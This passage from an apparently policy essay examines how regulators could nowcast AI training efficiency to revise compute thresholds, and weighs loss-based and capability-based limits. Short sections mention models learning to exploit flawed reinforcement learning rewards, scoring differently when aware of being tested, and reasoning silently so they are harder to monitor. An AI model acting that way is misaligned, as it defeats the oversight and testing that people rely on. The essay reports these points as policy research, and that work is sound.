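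As with payrolls, the remedy would be for the regulator to measure the level of efficiency again every year or two by a slower and more reliable method. Erben and colleagues ask whether enforcement authorities could dedicate resources to ablation studies, which remove one innovation at a time, but they note that these are prohibitively expensive at the scale of the largest models. A benchmark from smaller runs would still help, although the regulator would have to allow for gains that grow with scale.

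Adjusting the threshold by the change preserves any mistake in the original figure. If 10^25 was twice as high as it should have been when the regulator chose it, the adjusted threshold will also be twice as high as it should be. The other three rules have the same weakness because they also start from 10^25.

### Does Brainard's caution apply?

Brainard showed that policymakers who are unsure how strongly an instrument works should use it less. That doubt doesn't arise in converting efficiency into a threshold, because when efficiency doubles, halving the threshold keeps the same abilities covered by definition. The nowcast's error is uncertainty about current efficiency, which isn't in itself a reason to cut the threshold by less.

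Doubt about the effect does matter if the regulator wants to reduce the number of dangerous models. Developers might respond to a lower threshold by training smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, letting models reason for longer when people use them, or moving to another country. With the attenuation factor of 0.8 from the earlier example, the regulator would cut the threshold by 0.54 orders of magnitude instead of 0.68, to 2.9 × 10^24.

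But leaving a FLOP threshold unchanged adds uncertainty, and Brainard's formula assumes that doing nothing adds none. In the example, developers who stay just below an unchanged threshold can train models with 4.8 times as much effective compute as a year ago, and regulators have never seen what unregulated models with that much effective compute can do. Cutting the threshold in line with efficiency keeps unregulated models' abilities familiar to regulators, so if caution means staying close to what one knows, it favors the full cut.

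The case for moving slowly is stronger when a lower threshold reaches developers who have never dealt with the regulator. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run at around a million dollars, so a threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP would cover runs that cost about two million. Nobody knows how companies of that size would respond to duties designed for the largest ones. A regulator could at first require them only to report such runs, then add duties once it has seen the results.

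### What a low threshold costs

Setting the threshold too low can do a lot of harm. A safety evaluation is a modest extra expense for a company that spends a hundred million dollars on a training run, but it may prevent a company with a million-dollar budget from doing the run at all. Erben and colleagues warn that a threshold that catches a broad range of models could shut smaller developers out of the market and hold back research institutions.

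Covering too many models can also reduce safety. Each assessment may take substantial expertise, and regulators have few experts. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ranged from 25 to about 2,000 models. If inspectors have to spread their time over hundreds of mostly harmless models, they are more likely to miss a dangerous one.

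A low threshold is also harder to enforce. MIRI notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 on 1,000 chips. If the regulator can't detect violations, the rule mostly burdens developers who would have obeyed it anyway. MIRI also accepts that setting the threshold too low would forfeit a huge amount of value, and it chose a reporting threshold of 10^22 partly so that hobbyists wouldn't break the rule by accident.

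Uncertainty about the law burdens companies even when their models turn out to be exempt. A company planning a run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP can't tell whether the next revision will cover it, and may shrink the run or move it elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the broader problem as an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks.

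Regulators can reduce these costs without raising the threshold. California's SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Article 52 of the EU AI Act lets a provider argue that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk. If such provisions cut L to a third of its value, a cost ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1, and the best threshold in the example falls from 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^24.

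The harm done by a low threshold also depends on what the rule requires. If the rule covers a harmless model, a reporting requirement creates some unnecessary paperwork, while a ban means going without the model. This is a good reason to set more than one threshold, as MIRI's draft does, with the reporting threshold well below the threshold for a ban.

### A calendar and a revision policy

Statistical offices announce in advance when they will publish and revise their figures. A regulator could do the same with a nowcast of efficiency and the threshold based on it.

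The twice-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues suggest would be frequent enough to keep errors moderate. In the example, the nowcaster expected log10 efficiency to grow by 0.60 a year, which means efficiency would double every six months. A threshold that is right on the day of a review would be twice as high as it should be just before the next one. The regulator could instead choose the threshold that would be right midway between reviews, which would lower the plain nowcast threshold from 2.1 × 10^24 to about 1.5 × 10^24.

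Developers also need to know what is coming, because a training run typically takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing projected ranges for this purpose, using the growth of training compute. The nowcast allows a similar projection in the opposite direction. With an error of 0.20 in the annual growth rate, and treating the errors as independent, it gives:

| Date | Expected threshold | Range within one typical error |
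|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 to 3.2 × 10^24 |
| In six months | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.6 to 1.7 × 10^24 |
| In one year | 5.2 × 10^23 | 2.8 to 9.9 × 10^23 |

A company planning its runs can see that the rule will almost certainly apply to one of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and that whether it applies to one of 10^24 FLOP may depend on the starting date.

These figures are provisional, and the regulator should label them that way. At each review, the regulator could make the next period's figure binding and leave the later ones open to change. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the regulator three to four weeks before training begins. That notice could also fix the threshold for the run, so that a revision during training wouldn't make a lawful run unlawful.

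The regulator should also announce in advance what can change the threshold. New data could wait for the next review. A new method or definition should have its own date, and the old series should continue alongside it. An emergency review could follow if the nowcast moved by more than twice its typical error, which in the example is a factor of 2.4. Erben and colleagues suggest combining emergency changes with a minimum period between adjustments.

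Very small changes to the threshold aren't worth making, because the two standard ways of calculating a run's compute, from the hardware used and from the size of the model and its data, can differ by up to a factor of 2. A threshold of 1.19 × 10^24 would be more precise than anyone can enforce. Regulators could use only round values, such as 1, 2 and 5 times a power of ten. The plain nowcast would then give 2 × 10^24 and the 9-to-1 rule 10^24, and most small revisions wouldn't change the threshold.

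Finally, the regulator should keep a dated copy of every nowcast, with the data and code behind it. After a few years, the regulator could use these copies to measure how large the revisions usually are, and replace an assumed error of 0.19 with a measured one. The copies would also let a court judge a decision by what the regulator knew at the time.

Developers would have an incentive to manipulate the inputs under any review schedule. Erben and colleagues warn that they could time their disclosures to influence a review, or schedule training around it. Requiring developers to report compute and test results on fixed dates would make it harder to time disclosures, much as national statistical offices don't let firms choose when to return a survey. Scheduling training around a review is harder to prevent, because any announced cut to the threshold gives developers a reason to start their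 runs before it takes effect.

### Models trained before a revision

Suppose the threshold falls from 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A model trained a year ago with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would go from below the threshold to above it without having changed. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that a static threshold misses efficient new models while still flagging older, inefficient ones. Lowering the threshold for every model would catch the efficient new models but also flag more of the older, inefficient ones.

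A compute threshold can allow for later revisions if it is dated and each model is compared with the threshold for the time of its training. A year ago efficiency was 1, so the older model had an effective compute of 5 × 10^24, which is below the reference level of 10^25. A model trained today with the same 5 × 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 2.4 × 10^25, which is well above it. Erben and colleagues consider rules based on a model's development date and worry that they would significantly complicate regulation. But in an ability-based system, effective compute can't be calculated without that date.

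A developer could try to exploit this by improving an exempt model with new methods, which the laws and drafts handle in different ways. SB 53 adds the compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original total. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that was vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using models trained before it, even those above the 10^24 FLOP limit, but would ban further training of them beyond 10^23 FLOP.

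SB 53's method of adding up FLOP would be too lenient under a dated threshold. If a developer takes an old model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it for another 10^24 FLOP with today's methods, the plain total is 6 × 10^24. But the further training is equivalent to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP at last year's efficiency, which brings the total to 9.8 × 10^24, just under the reference level. Even this adjusted total is rough, because an efficiency gain measured for a whole training run may not apply to its last stage.

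Next year's data may show that today's efficiency was 0.90, which would have justified a threshold of 1.3 × 10^24. Reopening old cases would punish developers for relying on the official figure, so a regulator should normally apply the revision only to later runs. It also needs the power to act directly on any exempt model it finds to be dangerous.

### What existing provisions allow

Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk on the basis of an assessment, even if the model is below the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues conclude that the threshold therefore doesn't have to be perfect.

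The Commission can also amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which does not require a new act of parliament. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. In the example, efficiency doubles in that time. The AI Act sets no dates for reviewing the threshold.

EU law does not obviously call for a lower figure either. The threshold is meant to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and lowering it only as a last resort. They reason that 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic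 risk.

Their advice assumed that training compute was growing faster than efficiency, which they called highly uncertain. They acknowledged that faster efficiency gains could require a lower threshold. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 suggests that a lower threshold is now needed, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used far less than 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed them, even though it is meant to identify frontier models.

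Erben and colleagues also consider tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. This avoids estimating efficiency but requires nowcasting the largest run's compute, which companies usually keep secret. If outsiders estimate the largest run at 10^27 FLOP and the true figure is 4 × 10^26, the threshold will be 2.5 times too high.

California reviews its threshold on a fixed schedule, but the reviewing agency has less power to act. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the 10^26 definition. Only the Legislature can change the definition, and Reason Foundation doubts that the department will persuade lawmakers to do so. In the example, efficiency quadruples between annual reviews, and if lawmakers take another year to act, it grows about 16-fold in total.

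The department must aim for a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Under the text in AGORA, it must also favor definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply. A dated threshold would meet those conditions if the department published a single number for each period, even if the calculation behind it were complicated. But a threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger would go beyond the department's instructions. The Legislature noted that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and said this might require additional legislation.

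Changing the compute threshold may also not make the incidents that people worry about reportable. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said that the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a lower compute threshold alone might not have made the break-in reportable.

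Other proposals in California would give state agencies more discretion. In November 2026 the state recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies and an emergency power to shut models down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If every developer has basic duties, less depends on the exact compute threshold. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), from the local news site Focal News, describes a bill that comes closer to a revision calendar. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest companies can use for self-improving AI, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. The caps apply to how a company uses its compute, not to the size of a training run, but if a training threshold were also adjusted quarterly,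 efficiency would grow only about 1.4-fold between changes.

Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 is a single large correction. At the growth rate in the example, a tenfold cut makes up for about 20 months of progress, and the new figure then starts to go out of date like the old one. After the company's draft federal bill leaked in October 2026, David Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Sacks has a point about any fixed threshold, because more companies will reach 10^25 as compute gets cheaper. If the aim is to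 control dangerous abilities, however, his objection is a reason to lighten the duties on small developers rather than exempt them, because their models become more capable too.

The rules in this section best fit MIRI's draft treaty, because its limits are meant to prevent dangerous abilities wherever the frontier is. The treaty allows later changes to the thresholds, and its restrictions on algorithm research are meant to make such changes less necessary. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, monitors would probably check that developers used only methods from before the agreement. If that worked, efficiency would stop growing and a fixed threshold would remain accurate. MIRI describes the limit as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the treaty takes effect.

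The size of the gamble depends on how much efficiency grows before the treaty takes effect, which MIRI imagined would happen in one to two years. MIRI cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the limit would by then match one of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the methods known when MIRI wrote. But MIRI also noted that newer data pointed to a much faster trend, and the sixtyfold analysis discussed earlier, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), was also MIRI's. At 16-fold a year, the low end of that analysis's headline range, the same limit would match a run of between 1.6 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. To keep the 10^24 limit as strict as it was when MIRI proposed it, negotiators would have to write a formula into the treaty or agree on the number only when the treaty takes effect.

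## Where does the comparison with GDP fail?

An economist who nowcasts GDP learns within weeks how far the estimate was from the first official figure. The rules in the previous section depend on a regulator being able to learn something similar about training efficiency, but no statistical office measures it. This is one of five objections to the comparison, and widening the error range would not resolve all of them. Whether regulators should limit compute at all is a separate question.

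### Training efficiency has no final figure

Training efficiency has no final figure to check a nowcast against, so a nowcast could be wrong by a factor of 3 for years before anyone noticed. The output gap, which central banks have used for decades, has no final figure either. But economists can check their estimates of it indirectly, because inflation tends to rise when they underestimate the gap for long, as they did in the 1970s.

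The closest equivalent for AI is a model that reaches a known level of ability with less compute than the nowcast implied. Finding one shows that efficiency was higher than estimated. Showing that an estimate was too high is much harder, because a model that needs less compute may be possible even if nobody has trained one. Estimates based on known models will therefore tend to rise as more such models become known, unless the compute figures were wrong. A regulator that kept dated copies of its nowcasts could measure this tendency and correct for it.

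Controlled retraining could provide something closer to a final figure. The regulator would choose a reference model with known training compute. Each year, its engineers would use the best methods available to train new models of several sizes until one matched the reference model. Suppose the reference model took 10^25 FLOP and efficiency has since grown 4.8-fold. The matching run would take about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $2 million, based on MIRI's estimate of around $1 million for 10^24 FLOP. Trial runs at 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would add little more than $100,000 and would help show how the gain changes with scale.

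At the same prices, matching a reference model of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $200 million. Retraining is therefore a realistic benchmark for thresholds of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, but hardly for the largest models. The engineers would also know only public methods, so they would underestimate what a leading company can do. If a company later published a method it had already been using, the regulator would have to revise its estimates for past years upward.

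### Statistical offices can demand answers

Every five years the US Census Bureau conducts an economic census. Companies that receive it must answer by law, and can be fined if they refuse or give false answers. In return, the bureau may use the answers only for statistics, and an employee who leaks them faces up to five years in prison. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand the copies of census forms that a paper company had kept in its files. Congress responded the next year by protecting those copies too.

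AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to publish about efficiency, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some economic data are voluntary too. Federal law doesn't require employers to answer the monthly payroll survey, but they do have to file the unemployment insurance records that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses to correct it. AI regulators could likewise combine quick voluntary indicators with a slower compulsory count.

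A counterpart for AI would need a legal duty to report each large run's compute and test results on fixed dates, with one definition of what counts as training. The fines would have to be large enough to matter to companies that spend billions on chips. It would also need a separation like the one Congress defended in 1962, so that the office that estimates efficiency couldn't hand developers' answers to the agency that enforces the threshold. Developers would then have less reason to distort those answers. The enforcement agency would have to collect its own reports on individual runs.

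In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, propose a voluntary system that could supply much of the raw data. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the chip type, the hours used and, for many jobs, the model involved. It would convert the hours into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the share of compute used for each purpose. An independent auditor would check the result. The published shares wouldn't reveal training efficiency, but an auditor could use the logs to add up the compute for a particular model. Larsen and Dean argue that a later law would be faster to write and more workable if companies had already tested such a process.

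Confidentiality is harder to protect when there are so few companies. If an office published the average of two developers' figures, each could use its own figure to calculate the other's. Statistical offices normally withhold such figures. An AI regulator couldn't withhold its threshold, and if the threshold tracked the most efficient developer, competitors could learn something about that developer's progress from each change. Rounding the threshold would hide some of this information.

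Legal powers don't guarantee independence either. On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau had cut its job figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence. McEntarfer's four-year term didn't protect her. Five weeks later, the bureau's career staff, who compile the figures, announced the preliminary benchmark revision of −911,000 jobs.

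An office that nowcasts AI efficiency would face similar pressure, since an upward revision could bring some of the world's richest companies under stricter rules. It could publish its methods and release dates in advance, but outsiders couldn't reproduce its estimates because the data would be confidential, so a second body with access to the data would have to check them. Legislation could remove much of the gap between AI and economic statistics, though the small number of companies would remain a problem.

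### A rule can change what it measures

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. A good example is the Bank's "corset", which it used on and off from 1973 to 1980 to penalize banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by guaranteeing bills that companies could sell to other investors. The companies still got credit, but it no longer showed up in the money supply. When the scheme ended, business returned to the banks' books and the measured money supply jumped, although Britain was in a recession.

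Robert Lucas made a related point in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. Economists estimate how people behave under one policy and use the results to predict the effects of another, but people may change their behavior when the policy changes. For instance, higher inflation once seemed to bring lower unemployment, but this link weakened when people came to expect the inflation.

Both problems apply to compute thresholds. Developers can turn to methods that a threshold doesn't count, such as letting a finished model reason for longer when people use it. They began doing this without pressure from a threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were assuming more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were already turning to reasoning. The European and Californian thresholds both count later training, so developers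 can't evade them by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But neither threshold limits the experiments through which a company learns to train more efficiently.

Those experiments may matter more than the size of the final run. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心.

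The Lucas critique applies to the growth rate in the nowcast. Suppose log10 efficiency grew by 0.60 a year before a ban on larger runs. The ban gives developers a reason to put more effort into better methods, and growth rises to 0.75. A regulator who keeps assuming 0.60 will set the threshold at 1.4 times the correct level after one year and twice the correct level after two.

Central banks have the same difficulty in principle, since their decisions affect the economy they are trying to measure. But no company cuts its output to lower the GDP figure, whereas an AI developer may gain a great deal by staying below a threshold. The gain depends on the rule. A reporting duty costs little to obey, so few developers would redesign a model to avoid it, but a ban could make the redesign very profitable. A nowcast that can change its estimated growth rate will eventually catch up, but evidence from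 before a ban is a poor guide to what follows, so the regulator's estimates will be least reliable just after the ban takes effect.

### Some mistakes are permanent

The Federal Reserve can reverse an interest rate change at its next meeting, but nobody can recall an AI model once copies of its weights (the trained parameters) have spread. People with the weights can also keep improving the model with methods invented later.

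The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Ending the inflation of the 1970s took years and a deep recession, and developers can withdraw the many AI models that stay on their own computers. A compute threshold is only an early checkpoint, and a regulator can require further tests before release. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed another checkpoint. After training a new model that could advance the frontier, a company would wait for a period before using it to develop more powerful AI.

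Later checks work only if the weights are secure and the model isn't dangerous as soon as it exists. Otherwise a single mistake may be enough, and being right on average is little comfort. Suppose a regulator reviews its threshold twice a year and each time chooses a value with a 90 percent chance of being low enough. Over five years it sets ten thresholds. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is too high is

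1 − 0.9^10 = 65 percent

If the same error persists throughout, the chance stays at 10 percent. The true chance is probably between that and the figure for independent errors. To keep the chance at 10 percent with independent errors, the regulator would need to be about 99 percent sure at each review. In the previous section's example, this requirement lowers the threshold from 1.2 × 10^24 to about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

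GDP can fall, but training methods are hard to withdraw, and people who know how to train a model with less compute rarely forget. A regulator that finds its threshold was too high therefore can't expect efficiency to come back down. This is a good reason for a larger safety margin and better security, but not for preferring last year's estimate to a nowcast.

### Capability has no agreed unit

GDP growth of 4 percent is twice as fast as growth of 2 percent. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability supports comparisons like this. A test score can rank two people without measuring how much they differ in ability. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50 percent better.

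Epoch AI's index doesn't solve this, because the size of each step on its scale depends on the choice of S-shaped curve, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the data just as well. METR's measure of task length gives even stranger results if read as a direct scale of capability, because the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would then be larger than all earlier progress combined.

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to training efficiency, because compute is measured in FLOP and has a true zero. To say that a new model needs a tenth of the compute of an old one, we only need to know that the two are equally capable. Stretching or squeezing the capability scale doesn't change which models are equal.

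The problem returns when researchers calculate efficiency from distances on the scale. The sixfold estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, came from dividing a yearly gain of 0.297 units by 0.168, a value based on Meta's Llama models. If a unit at the frontier represents only two-thirds as much real improvement as a unit in the range of the Llama models, the gain becomes

e^(0.297 / (1.5 × 0.168)) = 3.2-fold

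A moderate distortion of the scale cuts the estimated annual efficiency gain by almost half. A regulator should prefer direct matches between models where it can get them.

Even comparing two models directly requires choosing which abilities to compare. Suppose a new model matches an older one at programming with a tenth of the compute, but needs half the compute to match it in biology. Efficiency has grown tenfold or twofold, depending on which ability the regulator cares about. Economists face a similar problem when they add computers and haircuts into one total, but they can use prices as weights. There are no accepted weights for programming and biology. If a law is meant to prevent one particular danger, the regulator can test for that danger without deciding how to measure general capability. If the law covers "advanced AI" in general, the regulator will still face the dispute over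 how to weight different abilities.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

If the compute needed for an ability keeps falling, perhaps regulators should limit something closer to the ability itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, or perplexity, which expresses the same quantity in another form. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage of the proposal, in which developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI in some specific way, such as by developing a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out.

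Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's scale reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, a fall of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss would drop from there to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70.

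A loss limit appeals to a regulator because loss already reflects improvements in pretraining. A developer that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute gains no advantage under such a limit. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who said that perplexity might not be exactly the right measure but was much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent speed-up.

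Companies would first have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models both have a loss of 3.0 per word, but one uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other uses 1.5, their losses per token are 2.5 and 2.0. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for and that they had not made a specific proposal. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove the difference.

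### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to show only the least a model can do.

Developers could also deliberately make the pretraining loss look worse. 机器之心 lists several ways, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or training for an additional goal besides predicting text. These changes needn't weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. Making a finished model score badly on capability tests is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

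The third drawback is that companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one has a flaw, heavy training can teach the model to exploit it. Anthropic also ran automated tests for misaligned behavior on four models that had gone through the same later training. 机器之心 reports that scores fell as the pretrained models got larger and stronger, from 3.19 to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 (lower is better).

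This is weak evidence for a claim about limits. The best and worst scores differ by only about 16 percent, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, noting that the best-scoring model was also the most aware of being tested. The comparison also doesn't show what happens when a company trains a small model much harder because it can't build a larger one. There is a risk on the other side too, since OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve as well.

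Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having such evaluators.

### Unused progress under a cap

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported a loss limit but preferred other ways of slowing AI down. They analyzed a simple version in which companies train no models with lower loss for at least a few months.

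They give an extreme example of how to game it. A model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet could be extremely capable. Subtler versions are possible because loss is the average surprise at each token, measured by the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a token makes up 1 percent of the test text, and a developer trains the model to consider it 3,000 times less likely. With natural logarithms, average loss rises by

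0.01 × ln 3,000 = 0.08

That equals the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on OpenAI's scale. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and try to recover hidden abilities with some extra training. They think that auditors would probably notice blatant gaming, but that it may be unclear whether an unusual training goal counts as gaming.

A more lasting problem is that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using to reach lower loss. If efficiency grows fourfold a year, a company that obeys the limit for a year could then start a run with four times the effective compute on the same chips. Lifting the limit could release this progress all at once, much as the end of the corset released bank lending. Someone could also steal the methods, or a company could break the agreement. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised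 this problem too.

Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay is still useful unless faster progress afterward does more harm than the extra time did good. Almost any way of slowing AI down builds up some unused capacity, and the authorities might lift the limit gradually or never. Larsen and colleagues would favor the proposal much more if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods. Larsen and Dean set out one alternative, a cap on the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

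A loss limit may also leave the most dangerous route open. Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Ivanov estimates from open models that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies. Halving it would still give regulators more time between reviews.

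### Do the alternatives avoid revisions?

Each possible limit leaves the regulator with something to estimate:

| Limit on | When the developer knows the figure | What the regulator still has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | before training, approximately | growth in training efficiency |
| Pretraining loss | during pretraining | gains from later training |
| Score on a capability index | after training | which score is dangerous, and how revisions to the index affect it |

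A loss limit removes the need to estimate pretraining efficiency, but it still goes out of date. At the rates Ivanov found for open models, open models held to a fixed limit would gain almost 14 points in two years, about as much as the best open models normally gain in one. The regulator would have to tighten the limit to keep covering the same abilities, and would need a nowcast of progress in later training to know by how much.

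The relation between loss and capability can also change. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast as before since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the capability index. A regulator who used older models to estimate the dangerous level of loss could therefore set that level too high or too low.

A capability limit includes every source of progress, but it is again subject to data revisions. Epoch AI's method estimates the difficulty of tests and the capability of models together, so results from new tests can change old models' scores. A revision could therefore push a model over the limit without further training. The regulator would have to keep dated versions of the index, as the Philadelphia Fed does for GDP. The regulator would also learn the score only after the model existed, which is late if the main fear is theft or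 loss of control.

Compute remains useful as a first filter before training. A regulator could then check loss during pretraining and test capabilities before wider use. A regulator that used all three would depend less on any one estimate, but it would still need a nowcast of training efficiency to decide which runs to check.
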